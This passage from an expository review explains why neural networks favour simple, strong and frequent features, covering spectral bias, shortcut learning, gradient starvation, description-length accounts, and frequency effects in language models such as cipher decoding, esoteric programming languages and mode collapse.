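The weakest assumption is that K stays constant. K is nearly constant for very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. According to *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022), the initial kernel of a network with layers of m units typically differs from its infinite-width limit by about 1/√m. The paper shows that a network inherits the kernel's bias at the start of training even if its width grows only in proportion to the number of examples. If the weights later move far enough to change K, the initial eigenvalues no longer predict how fast each mode is learned. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) argues that fixed-kernel theories offer little guidance on how to modify a finite-width network to reduce the bias.

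Even with a constant K, the modes are sine waves only in special cases, such as when the inputs are evenly spaced on a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between them. When the data are uneven, function frequency and occurrence frequency can interact. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) cites earlier work by Basri and colleagues, which found that networks learn faster where training examples are denser, and so learn higher frequencies there sooner.

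The derivation also assumes squared error and plain gradient descent, but networks tend to learn low frequencies first under other losses and optimisers too. Xu and colleagues observed this with cross-entropy loss. A 2025 review, *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, reports it under quasi-Newton optimisers, which use estimates of the loss's curvature to adjust their steps. In the linearised setting, these adjustments should narrow the gap in learning speed between modes, so differences in eigenvalues are probably not the whole explanation. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives a broader explanation based on smoothness. A network built from smooth components computes a smooth function, and high frequencies contribute little to such functions or to how they change during training.

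The order has exceptions. In *Is the Frequency Principle always valid?*, Zhai (2025) studies shallow ReLU networks on a sphere and concludes that the principle is "a tendency rather than a rule", because high frequencies can converge faster for some initial conditions and error distributions. This depends partly on how speed is measured. Zhai compares absolute rates of change, whereas Rahaman and colleagues measured each wave as a fraction of its target amplitude. With η = 0.1, a mode with λ = 1 and an error of 0.001 improves by 0.0001 in one step, while a mode with λ = 0.01 and an error of 1 improves by 0.001. The second improvement is ten times as large, but it removes only a thousandth of that mode's error, while the first removes a tenth. The kernel formula therefore predicts some violations in Zhai's sense.

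### The activation function

*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) shows that a different activation function can remove the bias. It compares ReLU with the Hat function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there. Once a ReLU unit is active, it affects the output for all larger inputs, so neighbouring units do nearly the same thing. As a result, in a one-layer network where only the output weights are trainable, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue grows as the fourth power of the number of units. A narrow Hat unit affects only a short range of inputs. With suitably scaled Hat units, the ratio stays bounded however many there are, and all the modes converge at similar speeds.

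When Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten sine waves, a ReLU network had a training loss of about 10⁻³ after 80,000 passes through the data, while a Hat network of the same size reached 10⁻²² after 800 passes. But the Hat network also started with larger weights and used a different learning rate. Since larger weights weaken the simplicity bias in some other networks, such as those with tanh, this experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the activation function. Their analysis of the one-layer network is better evidence on that point.

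Removing spectral bias also has a drawback. In a test with noisy targets, Hat networks fitted noise of every frequency at about the same speed, so early stopping would no longer filter out the high-frequency noise.

Smooth activation functions such as tanh can have a stronger spectral bias than ReLU. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) points out that ReLU's kink makes rough functions easier to represent. The finding that tanh networks often compute more complex functions than ReLU networks seems to conflict with this, but the complex tanh networks had large weights, which can account for the difference. Xu and colleagues prove that in a one-layer tanh network with small weights, the lower of two frequencies has the larger gradient for all but an exponentially small share of weight settings.

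For time series, *FreIE* (2025) found spectral bias in both linear and nonlinear forecasting models, and changing the activation function did little to reduce it. A linear model has no activation function, so its bias must come from something else. *A Unified Frequency Principle for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning* (2026) extends the principle to quantum models, so the tendency is not confined to one type of network. Engineers can still weaken it by replacing individual components, for example by using hat activations or giving the network sines and cosines of its inputs.

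### Measurements on image classifiers

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured spectral bias in six modern networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ten trained on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-10, they mixed a wave of known frequency into the training labels and checked whether the network's predictions for new images followed it. The networks fitted waves of low enough frequency almost immediately, but never learned waves of high enough frequency in 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily.

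Their other method, which does not alter the labels, was to blend one test image gradually into another and record how the network's output changed along the way. As training went on, the output of the CIFAR-10 networks changed more slowly along paths between images of the same class and faster along paths between images of different classes. The gap between the two rates was larger in more accurate networks, whether the improvement in accuracy came from a better architecture, more data or longer training.

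A good classifier's output should therefore be nearly constant within a class and change sharply at the boundary with the next, which takes high frequencies as well as low ones. On ImageNet, the gap between paths within a class and paths between classes also widened during training, but in some networks the output varied faster along both. ResNet50, which was examined more closely, had higher frequencies within the more varied classes. A class that contains very different pictures probably needs a more complicated function.

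One weakness of this method is that a blend of two photographs rarely looks like a real photograph. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest using paths that stay closer to natural images. They also could not fully explain why a network fitted label noise more readily when the noise depended on broad patterns in the image than on fine ones. Natural photographs contain more broad patterns, which may be the reason, but the architecture might also favour them.

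### Spectral bias and simplicity bias

Spectral bias concerns the order in which a network learns, while simplicity bias concerns the function it settles on. The two look alike when simplicity is measured by smoothness, which *Spectral methods* (Belis, Bowles and colleagues, 2026) treats as a common form of simplicity. But a network can learn all the slow waves first and still learn every fast one later, so the two biases lead to the same result mainly when training stops early or when a slow function already fits all the examples.

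The measures of simplicity can also conflict. Like the sawtooth with a thousand teeth, the function sin(1000x) varies very fast but has a short description. A sum of ten slow waves, each with an amplitude of twenty random binary digits, varies slowly, but describing it takes about 200 bits for the amplitudes alone. The fast sine is therefore simpler by Kolmogorov complexity, while the slow sum is simpler by frequency. Experiments by Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a ReLU network would learn the slow sum first.

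Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks generalised on only one of three versions of a remainder task, the one whose answer alternates most slowly, although programs for all three are about equally long. Together with the failures on parity, this suggests that a function's frequency is a better predictor than its program length of how easily ReLU networks learn it.

The bear's red ear tag shows why the choice of measure matters for shortcuts. The ear-tag rule is short, but the tag covers only a few pixels, so a classifier that follows the rule must change its answer completely in response to a small change in the image. Whiteness involves far more pixels, so a function based on it can change more gradually. Spectral bias therefore predicts that a network will learn whiteness before the tag, even if both are equally common and reliable. That prediction is less certain for convolutional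 networks, which apply the same small detectors all over an image and may pick up a red patch easily.

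## How a simple feature displaces a complex one

Real data usually contain several features that predict the label, and a network could in principle use all of them. Spectral bias implies only that a network learns the slowly varying ones first. Shah and colleagues, who devised the example of the swans and bears, built datasets to test whether networks later learn the rest.

### Linear features and slabs

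In Shah and colleagues' synthetic data, each feature is a number that predicts the label by itself. A linear feature lies between 0.1 and 1 in one class and between −1 and −0.1 in the other, so one threshold at 0 separates the classes. A "slab" feature's range is split into bands that alternate between the two classes. A classifier needs four thresholds to separate five bands and six to separate seven. They count a feature as simpler if a classifier needs fewer linear pieces to get the best accuracy from it, and ranking features by function frequency gives the same order.

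One dataset has 50,000 examples with fifty features, all perfectly reliable. One feature is linear and the other 49 are five-band slabs. A rotation then mixes all fifty features into every input number.

Any one of the features is enough for 100% accuracy, so accuracy can't show which ones a network uses. To find out, the researchers shuffle one feature's values among the test examples, which preserves the feature's usual range of values but removes any information about the label. If the network's performance drops to chance, it was relying on that feature alone. If its outputs stay the same, it wasn't using the feature.

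Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' performance to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once didn't affect performance, and the distribution of the networks' scores stayed virtually the same. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. The networks also relied on a single five-band slab when the other features were seven-band slabs, so they favour the simpler feature even when it isn't linear. A network with 2,000 hidden units still used only the simple feature when there were 249 complex ones.

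As a control, Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and kept the number of examples the same. The networks then learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn. The presence of the simple feature had kept the networks from learning them.

Changing the optimiser, the activation function (including to tanh), the weight decay, or the starting weights from a tenth to ten times their usual size made no difference. Combining several networks or training on deliberately perturbed inputs did not make the networks use the complex features either.

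Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a ReLU network with one hidden layer. In the proof, the linear feature is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The slab feature is 0 in one class, and 1 or −1 with equal probability in the other. The remaining inputs are noise. With d inputs in total, after a few training steps the weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature. Informally, this happens because the slab feature averages zero in both classes. Examples where it is 1 change its weight in one direction, examples where it is −1 change it in the other, and the changes nearly cancel. Every example changes the linear feature's weight in the same direction.

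### Digits above photographs

In an image test, the researchers joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs. Images in one class showed a 0 and a car, and images in the other showed a 1 and a truck. Four standard image classifiers, including ResNet50, learned to separate the classes perfectly. Shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect. Yet the photographs are informative, since a classifier trained on them alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Other pairs of digits and objects gave the same result.

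Ignoring the photographs cost the classifiers nothing on ordinary test images, but if a truck appears with a 0, they confidently answer "car".

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the test with a four-layer fully connected network. Replacing each digit with one from the other class made nearly every answer wrong, while replacing the photographs in the same way changed almost nothing. Training with Muon, a newer optimiser that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features, did not help.

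Yunis then trained a series of networks on the same images, barring each from using the directions in weight space that had been most prominent in the networks before it. In the first network, the two most prominent directions in the first layer were digit detectors. Later networks relied heavily on the photographs, and swapping these made more than 60% of their answers wrong. They also made more errors on ordinary new images, since the photographs are harder to classify. So a network can learn the complex feature while the simple one is still in the data, if something stops it from using the simple one. The method barely helped in larger networks, and Yunis suspects that they relearned the same features in a rearranged form.

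### When the simple feature is less reliable

Shah and colleagues also tried a linear feature that was less reliable than the others. In a tenth of the examples, they replaced its value with a random number between −0.1 and 0.1, unrelated to the label. A classifier that uses only this feature must guess on those examples and gets half of them right, so its accuracy can reach 95% at best. The other 49 features were seven-band slabs, each 100% reliable. The training set had 40,000 examples, enough for the same networks to reach about 100% accuracy on new data when the linear feature was absent.

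The networks still relied on the linear feature alone. They got about 95% of new examples right, and shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to chance. These were the best networks from a search over 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay.

Most networks still scored above 99% on the training examples, though. The linear feature can't account for that, so they must have memorised most of the ambiguous examples one by one. About 2,000 training examples were on the wrong side of the threshold, so these networks computed a simple rule with a long list of exceptions. A rule with six thresholds on one slab feature would have fitted every example. A preference for simple features can therefore lead to a function that is more complex than necessary, which matters for premise 1, that networks settle on simple functions.

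*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. The researchers generated data from two imperfect linear features and made one of them more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. They compared how much the network relied on each feature with how much the statistically best classifier did.

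When both features were 90% reliable, the networks relied too heavily on the amplified one. With enough amplification they did so even when it was less reliable, for example when it was 85% reliable but 64 times as strong as the other feature, which was 90% reliable. The bias grew with the number of layers. It was small in linear models and larger in networks with ReLU or tanh units.

Both of these features need only one threshold, so they are equally simple by Shah and colleagues' measure. A feature can evidently displace another by being stronger, even if it is no simpler. Hermann and colleagues found the same with images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was a clue to the label. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, favoured the larger shape's colour even when it was the less reliable clue. It might therefore favour a bear's whiteness over its red ear tag.

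### Gradient starvation

A head start explains why a network learns the simple feature first, but not why it then fails to learn the others. One explanation is that once the simple feature has lowered the loss, little gradient remains for learning the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for this, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

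Let the label y be 1 or −1 and let the network's output be f. The cross-entropy loss for one example is

loss = log(1 + e^(−yf)), and its slope with respect to f is −y(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the network gives the correct label. Every weight update from this example contains the factor 1 − p, whichever feature the weight belongs to. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so the example's influence shrinks fifty-fold.

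Suppose a network computes f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ = y is a strong feature and x₂ = 0.1y is a weak one. Both features predict the label perfectly, and both weights start at zero. Each training step changes w₂ by a tenth as much as w₁, and x₂ is a tenth the size of x₁, so the weak feature contributes only a hundredth as much to the output. The network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 when yf is about 4.6, with 4.55 coming from the strong feature and 0.05 from the weak one. If the strong feature then indicates the wrong class in a new example while the weak one indicates the right class, the network gives the wrong class a probability of about 99%. Trained on the weak feature alone, the network would have reached the same confidence in the correct class, but a hundred times more slowly.

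In Pezeshki and colleagues' formal definition, feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the trained network's response to j:

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

Here s_i is the strength of feature i, and z_j* is the response to feature j at the end of training. In the example, doubling s for the strong feature cuts the weak feature's contribution at p = 0.99 from about 0.05 to 0.01.

"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" proves that starvation occurs under cross-entropy loss when two features differ in strength and overlap slightly in the examples they affect. The proof uses the linearised analysis of very wide networks, so a "feature" here is a direction in the neural tangent kernel, which may not be something recognisable such as colour. Under cross-entropy, progress in one direction changes the factor 1 − p for all of them, whereas under squared error it would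 not affect the others.

In one experiment, a ReLU network was trained to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just fit between the groups. The network relied on only one coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, a different optimiser and other architectures didn't restore the curve.

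In the worked example, a linear model relies too much on a strong feature, whereas Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models, probably because their features were imperfect. When a strong feature is sometimes wrong, the remaining errors continue to train the weak one. A linear model with few usable inputs can't remove those errors by memorising examples, but a large nonlinear network often can.

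Pezeshki and colleagues also report an experiment with coloured digits, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images, and an ordinarily trained network scored 23.7% on the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. The best classifier for the training data would therefore follow colour whenever colour and shape disagreed, and it would score 10% on the test images. A bias towards simple features is not needed to explain why the network relied on colour.

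### The cost of a rule in bits

Marty and colleagues explain the competition by description length, the number of bits needed to state a model and then to state the labels with its help. An ideal learner with N training examples picks the model with the lowest total:

total cost = model cost + N × excess data cost

The excess code length is the average number of extra bits per example that a model needs compared with the best possible predictions. The total description length includes the bits that describe the model only once, but it includes these extra bits for every example. Simple models therefore have the shortest total length when data are scarce, but more accurate models overtake them as the number of examples grows.

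Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.2 extra bits per example, while a complex rule takes 5,100 bits to describe and needs no extra bits. The complex rule's description is 5,000 bits longer, so it uses fewer bits in total only after 5,000 / 0.2 = 25,000 examples.

| Bits the shortcut wastes per example | Approximate accuracy of the shortcut | Examples before the complex rule wins |
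| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 97% | 25,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.9% | 500,000 |
| 0 | 100% | never |

(The accuracies assume that the complex rule is always right and that nothing reveals where the shortcut will fail.)

The last row describes the digits and photographs. The digits waste nothing, so no quantity of similar images would make the photographs worth learning.

To apply the formula, Marty and colleagues estimate each rule's model cost for a neural network. They shuffle every feature except one and train networks on more and more of the resulting data. At each dataset size, they measure how well the network predicts the next batch of labels. The model cost is the total excess loss before the predictions stop improving. If a network can only guess between two classes for the first 1,000 examples and is always right afterwards, the model cost is about 1,000 bits, one for each guess.

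### When more data helps and when it harms

The account was tested on a small fully connected network that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the correct label, and its colour matched the label 75% of the time. As the formula predicts, the network used colour when it had few training examples and shape when it had many. The number of examples at which it switches is a lower limit on the data needed for a robust model.

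In another version, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape was right at most 85% of the time. Red meant "at least 5" in half of the images and "below 5" in the other half, so colour alone was useless. But a column of pixels at the edge of each image contained one of 100 patterns, and the pattern showed which half the image belonged to. A network that memorised all the patterns could interpret the colours and predict every label, including the flipped ones.

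Memorising 100 patterns requires a more complex model, so the formula predicts that the network will use shape until it has enough examples to justify the added complexity. The trained networks again behaved as predicted, with their reliance on shape peaking at intermediate amounts of data and then declining as they learned the patterns. Past this peak, more data makes the model less robust, because images from a new source would not contain the same patterns. In this case, the preference for simplicity protects the network from a complex shortcut until it has enough data to learn it.

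Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the features and the number of patterns. To locate the switch in trained networks, they shuffled each feature in the test images and found the training-set size at which shuffling one began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, and most were nearly equal. Networks switched to shape with less training data when colour was less reliable, and they needed more data to switch to the patterns when there were more of them.

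The account has limitations, several of which the researchers acknowledge. It assumes that each candidate model uses a separate set of features, some of them perfectly predictive. Real tasks tend to have many partly predictive features that interact, and a network may blend them. Even in these experiments, the networks switched features gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The researchers used only a small network and simple images, because each estimate of a model's complexity requires training many networks from scratch.

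The correlation is also weaker evidence about simplicity than it seems, because model cost here measures how many examples a network needs to learn a feature, which already depends on what is easy for networks to learn. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate features can predict which one a network will use when they occur together, but not that networks prefer functions with short programs.

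### Can the account explain the worse feature's win?

Shah and colleagues' 95% accurate feature is hard for the description-length account to explain, because the networks relied on it although perfectly accurate alternatives were available. The feature leaves the label a coin toss in a tenth of the examples, so encoding the labels takes an extra 0.1 bits per example on average, or 4,000 bits over 40,000 examples. Memorising the ambiguous labels would take about the same, one bit for each of the 4,000 examples. An ideal learner would therefore keep the linear feature only if a slab rule took at least 4,000 more bits to describe.

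A slab rule takes a much shorter program than that. The program needs six thresholds, plus 50 numbers to locate a slab feature in the rotated data, which comes to 560 bits at ten bits each. So the networks did not find the shortest description of their training data, which counts against the view that they are biased towards short programs.

Measured by how hard it is to learn, the slab rule could well come to more than 4,000 bits. It would if a network needed more than 4,000 examples before it could use the slabs to predict better than chance. Shah and colleagues report only that 40,000 examples were enough. Their finding is therefore compatible with Marty and colleagues' account, but only because that account counts a rule's bits by how hard the rule is to learn.

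Gradient starvation leads to a similar threshold. Once the network has learned the linear feature, it makes almost no errors on the 36,000 clear examples, so only the 4,000 ambiguous ones still provide much gradient for learning the slabs. If 4,000 are too few, the network can only memorise them, as these networks mostly did.

Both explanations imply that, with enough data, the model would use the slabs instead of the linear feature. If the slabs required 20,000 more bits than the linear feature, for example, the model would switch at about 200,000 examples. Shah and colleagues used only one training-set size, so their experiment doesn't test this prediction.

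A network's starting weights also affect which features it uses. Shah and colleagues took a network that already used slab features perfectly, then trained it on data that also contained a reliable linear feature. It began to use the linear feature but still relied partly on the slabs. When they started from weights halfway between the original network's weights and random ones, the trained network used only the linear feature. This is consistent with Marty and colleagues' account, in which how difficult a rule is for a learner depends on what it already knows. They suggest that pretraining makes complex rules less difficult, so a learner can use them with less data.

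### Evidence from realistic data

Most of this evidence comes from small networks or artificial data. The classifiers that ignored the photographs were full-sized by the standards of 2020, but they were trained on artificial data in which a digit above each photograph indicated the correct label.

Studies of more natural images find similar behaviour, though they seldom isolate simplicity as the cause. Hermann and colleagues report that standard image classifiers can be more sensitive to backgrounds and other secondary features than the predictive value of those features justifies. Making the features more available in naturalistic images increased this bias. This supports the idea that availability matters outside synthetic data, but availability includes size and strength as well as simplicity.

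Yunis provides indirect evidence that single networks leave useful features unlearned. He trained networks on ImageNet, then measured how well a linear readout of their internal activity could classify CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One wide network scored 25.1%, while a group of smaller networks trained from different random starting weights scored 29.8% despite having fewer parameters. The smaller networks had evidently learned features that the wide one lacked, but the comparison doesn't show whether those features were the complex ones.

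*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) examines Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures in which the background usually indicates whether the bird is a land or water species. It compares the correct label with two shortcuts. The network learned one shortcut faster than the correct label and the other more slowly, and measured availability ranked all three in the same order. But measured availability also rose as a shortcut became more correlated with the label, so the measure does not cleanly separate how easily a feature is extracted from how reliably it predicts the label.

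Pezeshki and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond hair from dark in about 162,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Gender was correlated with hair colour in the training data. The network classified 94.6% of all faces correctly but only 40.4% of blond men, the group where it did worst. This shows that a correlated feature can greatly reduce accuracy on some real photographs. It is poor evidence that simple features displace complex ones, because hair colour is hardly more complex than gender. Blond men also made up only 0.85% of the training pictures, so the network may have done badly on them because they were rare.

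## Frequent patterns and rare ones

Premise 2 is that networks learn frequent patterns earlier and better than rare ones, as may have happened with the photographs of blond men. Testing it requires cases where the more frequent pattern is not also the simpler one.

### Regular and frequent

English past tenses provide such cases. A past tense is regular if it follows the rule "add -ed", and frequent if it occurs often. All four combinations exist:

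| | Regular | Irregular |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | wanted | went |
| Rare | ambled | smote |

Simplicity and frequency both affect how hard a past tense is to learn. "Ambled" is rare, but someone who has never come across it can form it from the rule. "Went" and "smote" both have to be remembered individually, but "went" is easier because it is more common.

People, too, do not always find the simplest patterns easiest to learn. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) points out that people notice mirror symmetry more easily than a repeated shape, although mirroring takes an extra operation. Endress suggests that evolution may have equipped us to learn whatever is frequent in our environment.

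For a neural network, frequency matters because training minimises an average. Let p_k be the share of training examples that contain pattern k, and L_k the average loss on those examples. If each example contains one pattern, the total is

L = Σ_k p_k L_k

and each pattern influences the gradient in proportion to p_k. Suppose every pattern has one weight to itself and L_k is half the squared error. Each training step then multiplies the error on pattern k by 1 − ηp_k. This is the formula for spectral bias with p_k in place of the eigenvalue, so a pattern that is a hundred times rarer takes roughly a hundred times as many steps to learn. Rarity therefore delays learning, and excludes a pattern only if training stops too soon.

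In practice, patterns share weights. Every regular verb trains the "add -ed" rule, so occurrences of "wanted" and "looked" also help the network learn "ambled". They don't help it learn "went", but "went" occurs often enough to be learned on its own. "Smote" is rare, so the network has few examples to learn it from, and the regular verbs push the network towards "smited".

The description-length account gives a threshold for exceptions. Suppose it takes 40 bits to store the fact that the past tense of "go" is "went". Without it, a model gives "went" only 1/32 of the probability it otherwise would, which costs log₂ 32 = 5 extra bits at every use. Over n uses, storing the exception saves

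5n − 40 bits

so it pays only after eight occurrences. If "went" occurs 400 times in a body of text, storing it saves 1,960 bits. If "smote" occurs three times, storing it wastes 25. In ten times as much text "smote" would occur about 30 times and storing it would save 110 bits, even though its share of the text is unchanged. Irregular forms in a living language should likewise survive mainly in common words. English speakers have kept "went" but mostly replaced "chid" with "chided".

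### Embers of Autoregression

Language models offer a good test, because researchers can estimate how common a task or phrase is in Internet text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, start from the task of predicting the next word. A model trained on it should favour the most probable continuation of its input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

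The first factor on the right measures how well an output accounts for the input, and the second measures how probable that output is as text in general. If a task has only one right answer, as decoding a cipher does, the first factor should be zero for every wrong answer, so the second should make no difference. But a network's estimates are imperfect. Suppose it estimates that "their names were chanted" matches a coded message 20 times as well as "their names were changed", but that "changed" is 100 times as likely in that sentence. It will then rate "changed" as five times as probable overall. GPT-4 made this mistake, writing "changed" where the correct decoding was "chanted". The argument holds even if the network does not calculate the two factors separately.

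To vary output probability, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled the words to make the sentence even less probable. The procedure for decoding a message is the same for all three versions.

Their journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), extends the tests to five models. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. The figures were 97% and 53% for reversing a list of words, and 83% and 2% for swapping every "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it. The probability of the input usually had little effect, but it made a large difference when the models had to give a public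 figure's birthday, which they could only know from training.

A sentence can be probable even if nobody has written it before, so output probability differs from how often something occurs. The tests of common and rare tasks therefore bear more directly on premise 2. The cipher in these tests shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers, and is over 100 times as common in Internet text as a shift of 12. Shifts of 1 and 3 are also common. GPT-4 got at least 50% of messages right with each of these three shifts and less than 3% with every other shift. The failures included a shift of 2, so small shifts are not simply easier.

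In this case, frequency and simplicity favour different solutions. One short program decodes all 25 shifts, whereas a model that handles only three has learned three special cases. If networks learned the shortest program, GPT-4 should have learned the general rule. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned something more general, but it too did best at 13.

Other pairs of tasks gave similar results. The models were better at computing (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)x + 31, which has no particular use. Several did better at Pig Latin, a word game that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "-ay", than at an invented version that adds "-uv" instead.

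McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare tasks are harder for these models, not that they are impossible. They also expect any system that learns statistically to be sensitive to how common a task is, so Premise 2 may be true of other statistical learners besides neural networks.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Output probability still affected its accuracy. It decoded 92% of the messages in the most probable group and 47% of those in the least probable.

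The difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared, partly because o1 did so well on both, but it reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When decoding shift ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well if the decoded sentence was probable, but did better with 13 if the sentence was improbable. Rare tasks could also require more intermediate text, even when accuracy was nearly the same. For example, o1 scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on those made from the second letters, but wrote far more intermediate text for the latter.

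Nobody seems to have rerun the full set of tasks on the models of 2025 and 2026. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) comes close with its tests of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. R1 decoded a nonsense string correctly, although its written reasoning repeatedly included the objection that the answer "does not make sense in English". It failed all five attempts to encode such a string with a shift of 3, four times by swapping two neighbouring letters. One string is weak evidence, but the errors fit the earlier pattern.

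Sharma and Chopra (2026) ran a larger test with rare programming languages in *EsoLang-Bench*. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. In five esoteric languages, which have 340 to 60,000 times fewer public code repositories than Python, no model solved more than about 11%, even when given the documentation.

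Rarity is not the only reason for this gap, because the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands. The scores also did not consistently follow rarity among the esoteric languages. Befunge-98 has about one twenty-fourth as many repositories as Brainfuck, yet GPT-5.4 at its best solved 11.2% of the problems in Befunge-98 and 6.2% in Brainfuck. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) found that even among ordinary languages, several models, most of them small, sometimes did no better in the widely used ones. However, a language's popularity is only a rough guide to how much of it a model saw in training.

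The gap shrank sharply when the models could edit files and run their programs without limit. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six models this way in four of the five languages. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, both often wrote a Python program that generated the required code, which turned a rare task into the common one of writing Python. When the researchers ruled this out, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29 in Brainfuck, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Weaker models gained much less from the tools. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%, although it scored within three percentage points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of mainstream programming.

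The gap between common and rare tasks has narrowed a great deal for the strongest models when they have time to reason or tools to use, but models still show signs of favouring what is familiar. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compares how well models answer questions from a table of real facts and from an altered table that contradicts them. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well on both when it only had to look up one cell. On the questions that required the most reasoning, it scored 18.92 percentage points lower with the altered table. Stronger models also had gaps, but smaller ones.

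### Rare facts

Most facts, such as a person's date of birth, are like irregular verbs in that no rule produces them. A model has to store each one separately, so the number of times a fact appears in the training data should matter a good deal.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) tests this by counting the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The more such documents there were, the more often models answered correctly. This held across several question sets and for models with up to 176 billion parameters. The paper reports both correlational and causal evidence.

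Letting a model look up relevant documents reduced its dependence on what it had seen in training. Larger models also answered more of the rare questions, but the paper estimates that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data. That estimate extrapolates from old models, and later ones differ in their data and training as well as their size. Still, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), concludes that growth has improved average performance while failures on rare knowledge persist.

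### Raters who prefer typical text

If half of all writers would continue a sentence one way and half another, a model that reproduced those frequencies would also split its answers evenly. Many chatbots instead give nearly the same answer every time, a failure known as mode collapse. Preference training, a form of fine-tuning, may be part of the cause. People rate the chatbot's responses, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training steers the chatbot towards responses with high predicted ratings, or rewards.

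Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer conventional text even when it is no better. They model the reward for a response y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the response's real quality, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model gave it before preference training, and α is the strength of the bias. Preference training also carries a penalty, with strength β, for moving too far from the original model. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is

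π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose three jokes are equally good, and the original model tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With no typicality bias, γ = 1 and the shares stay as they are. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, γ = 3, so each share is cubed and then rescaled. The model now tells the jokes 78%, 17% and 5% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues measured α using 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. They checked whether the more probable response in each pair got the higher rating for helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* gives estimates of 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which model supplies the probabilities, both clearly above zero. These values can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they are based on the log-probability per word fragment and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Some of the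 effect may also reflect a preference for clear writing, since the pairs were matched only on correctness and clear text may be more probable.

According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), more ratings would not solve the problem because they would contain the same bias. The paper also found that fine-tuning on example responses, without ratings, can make a model's answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data.

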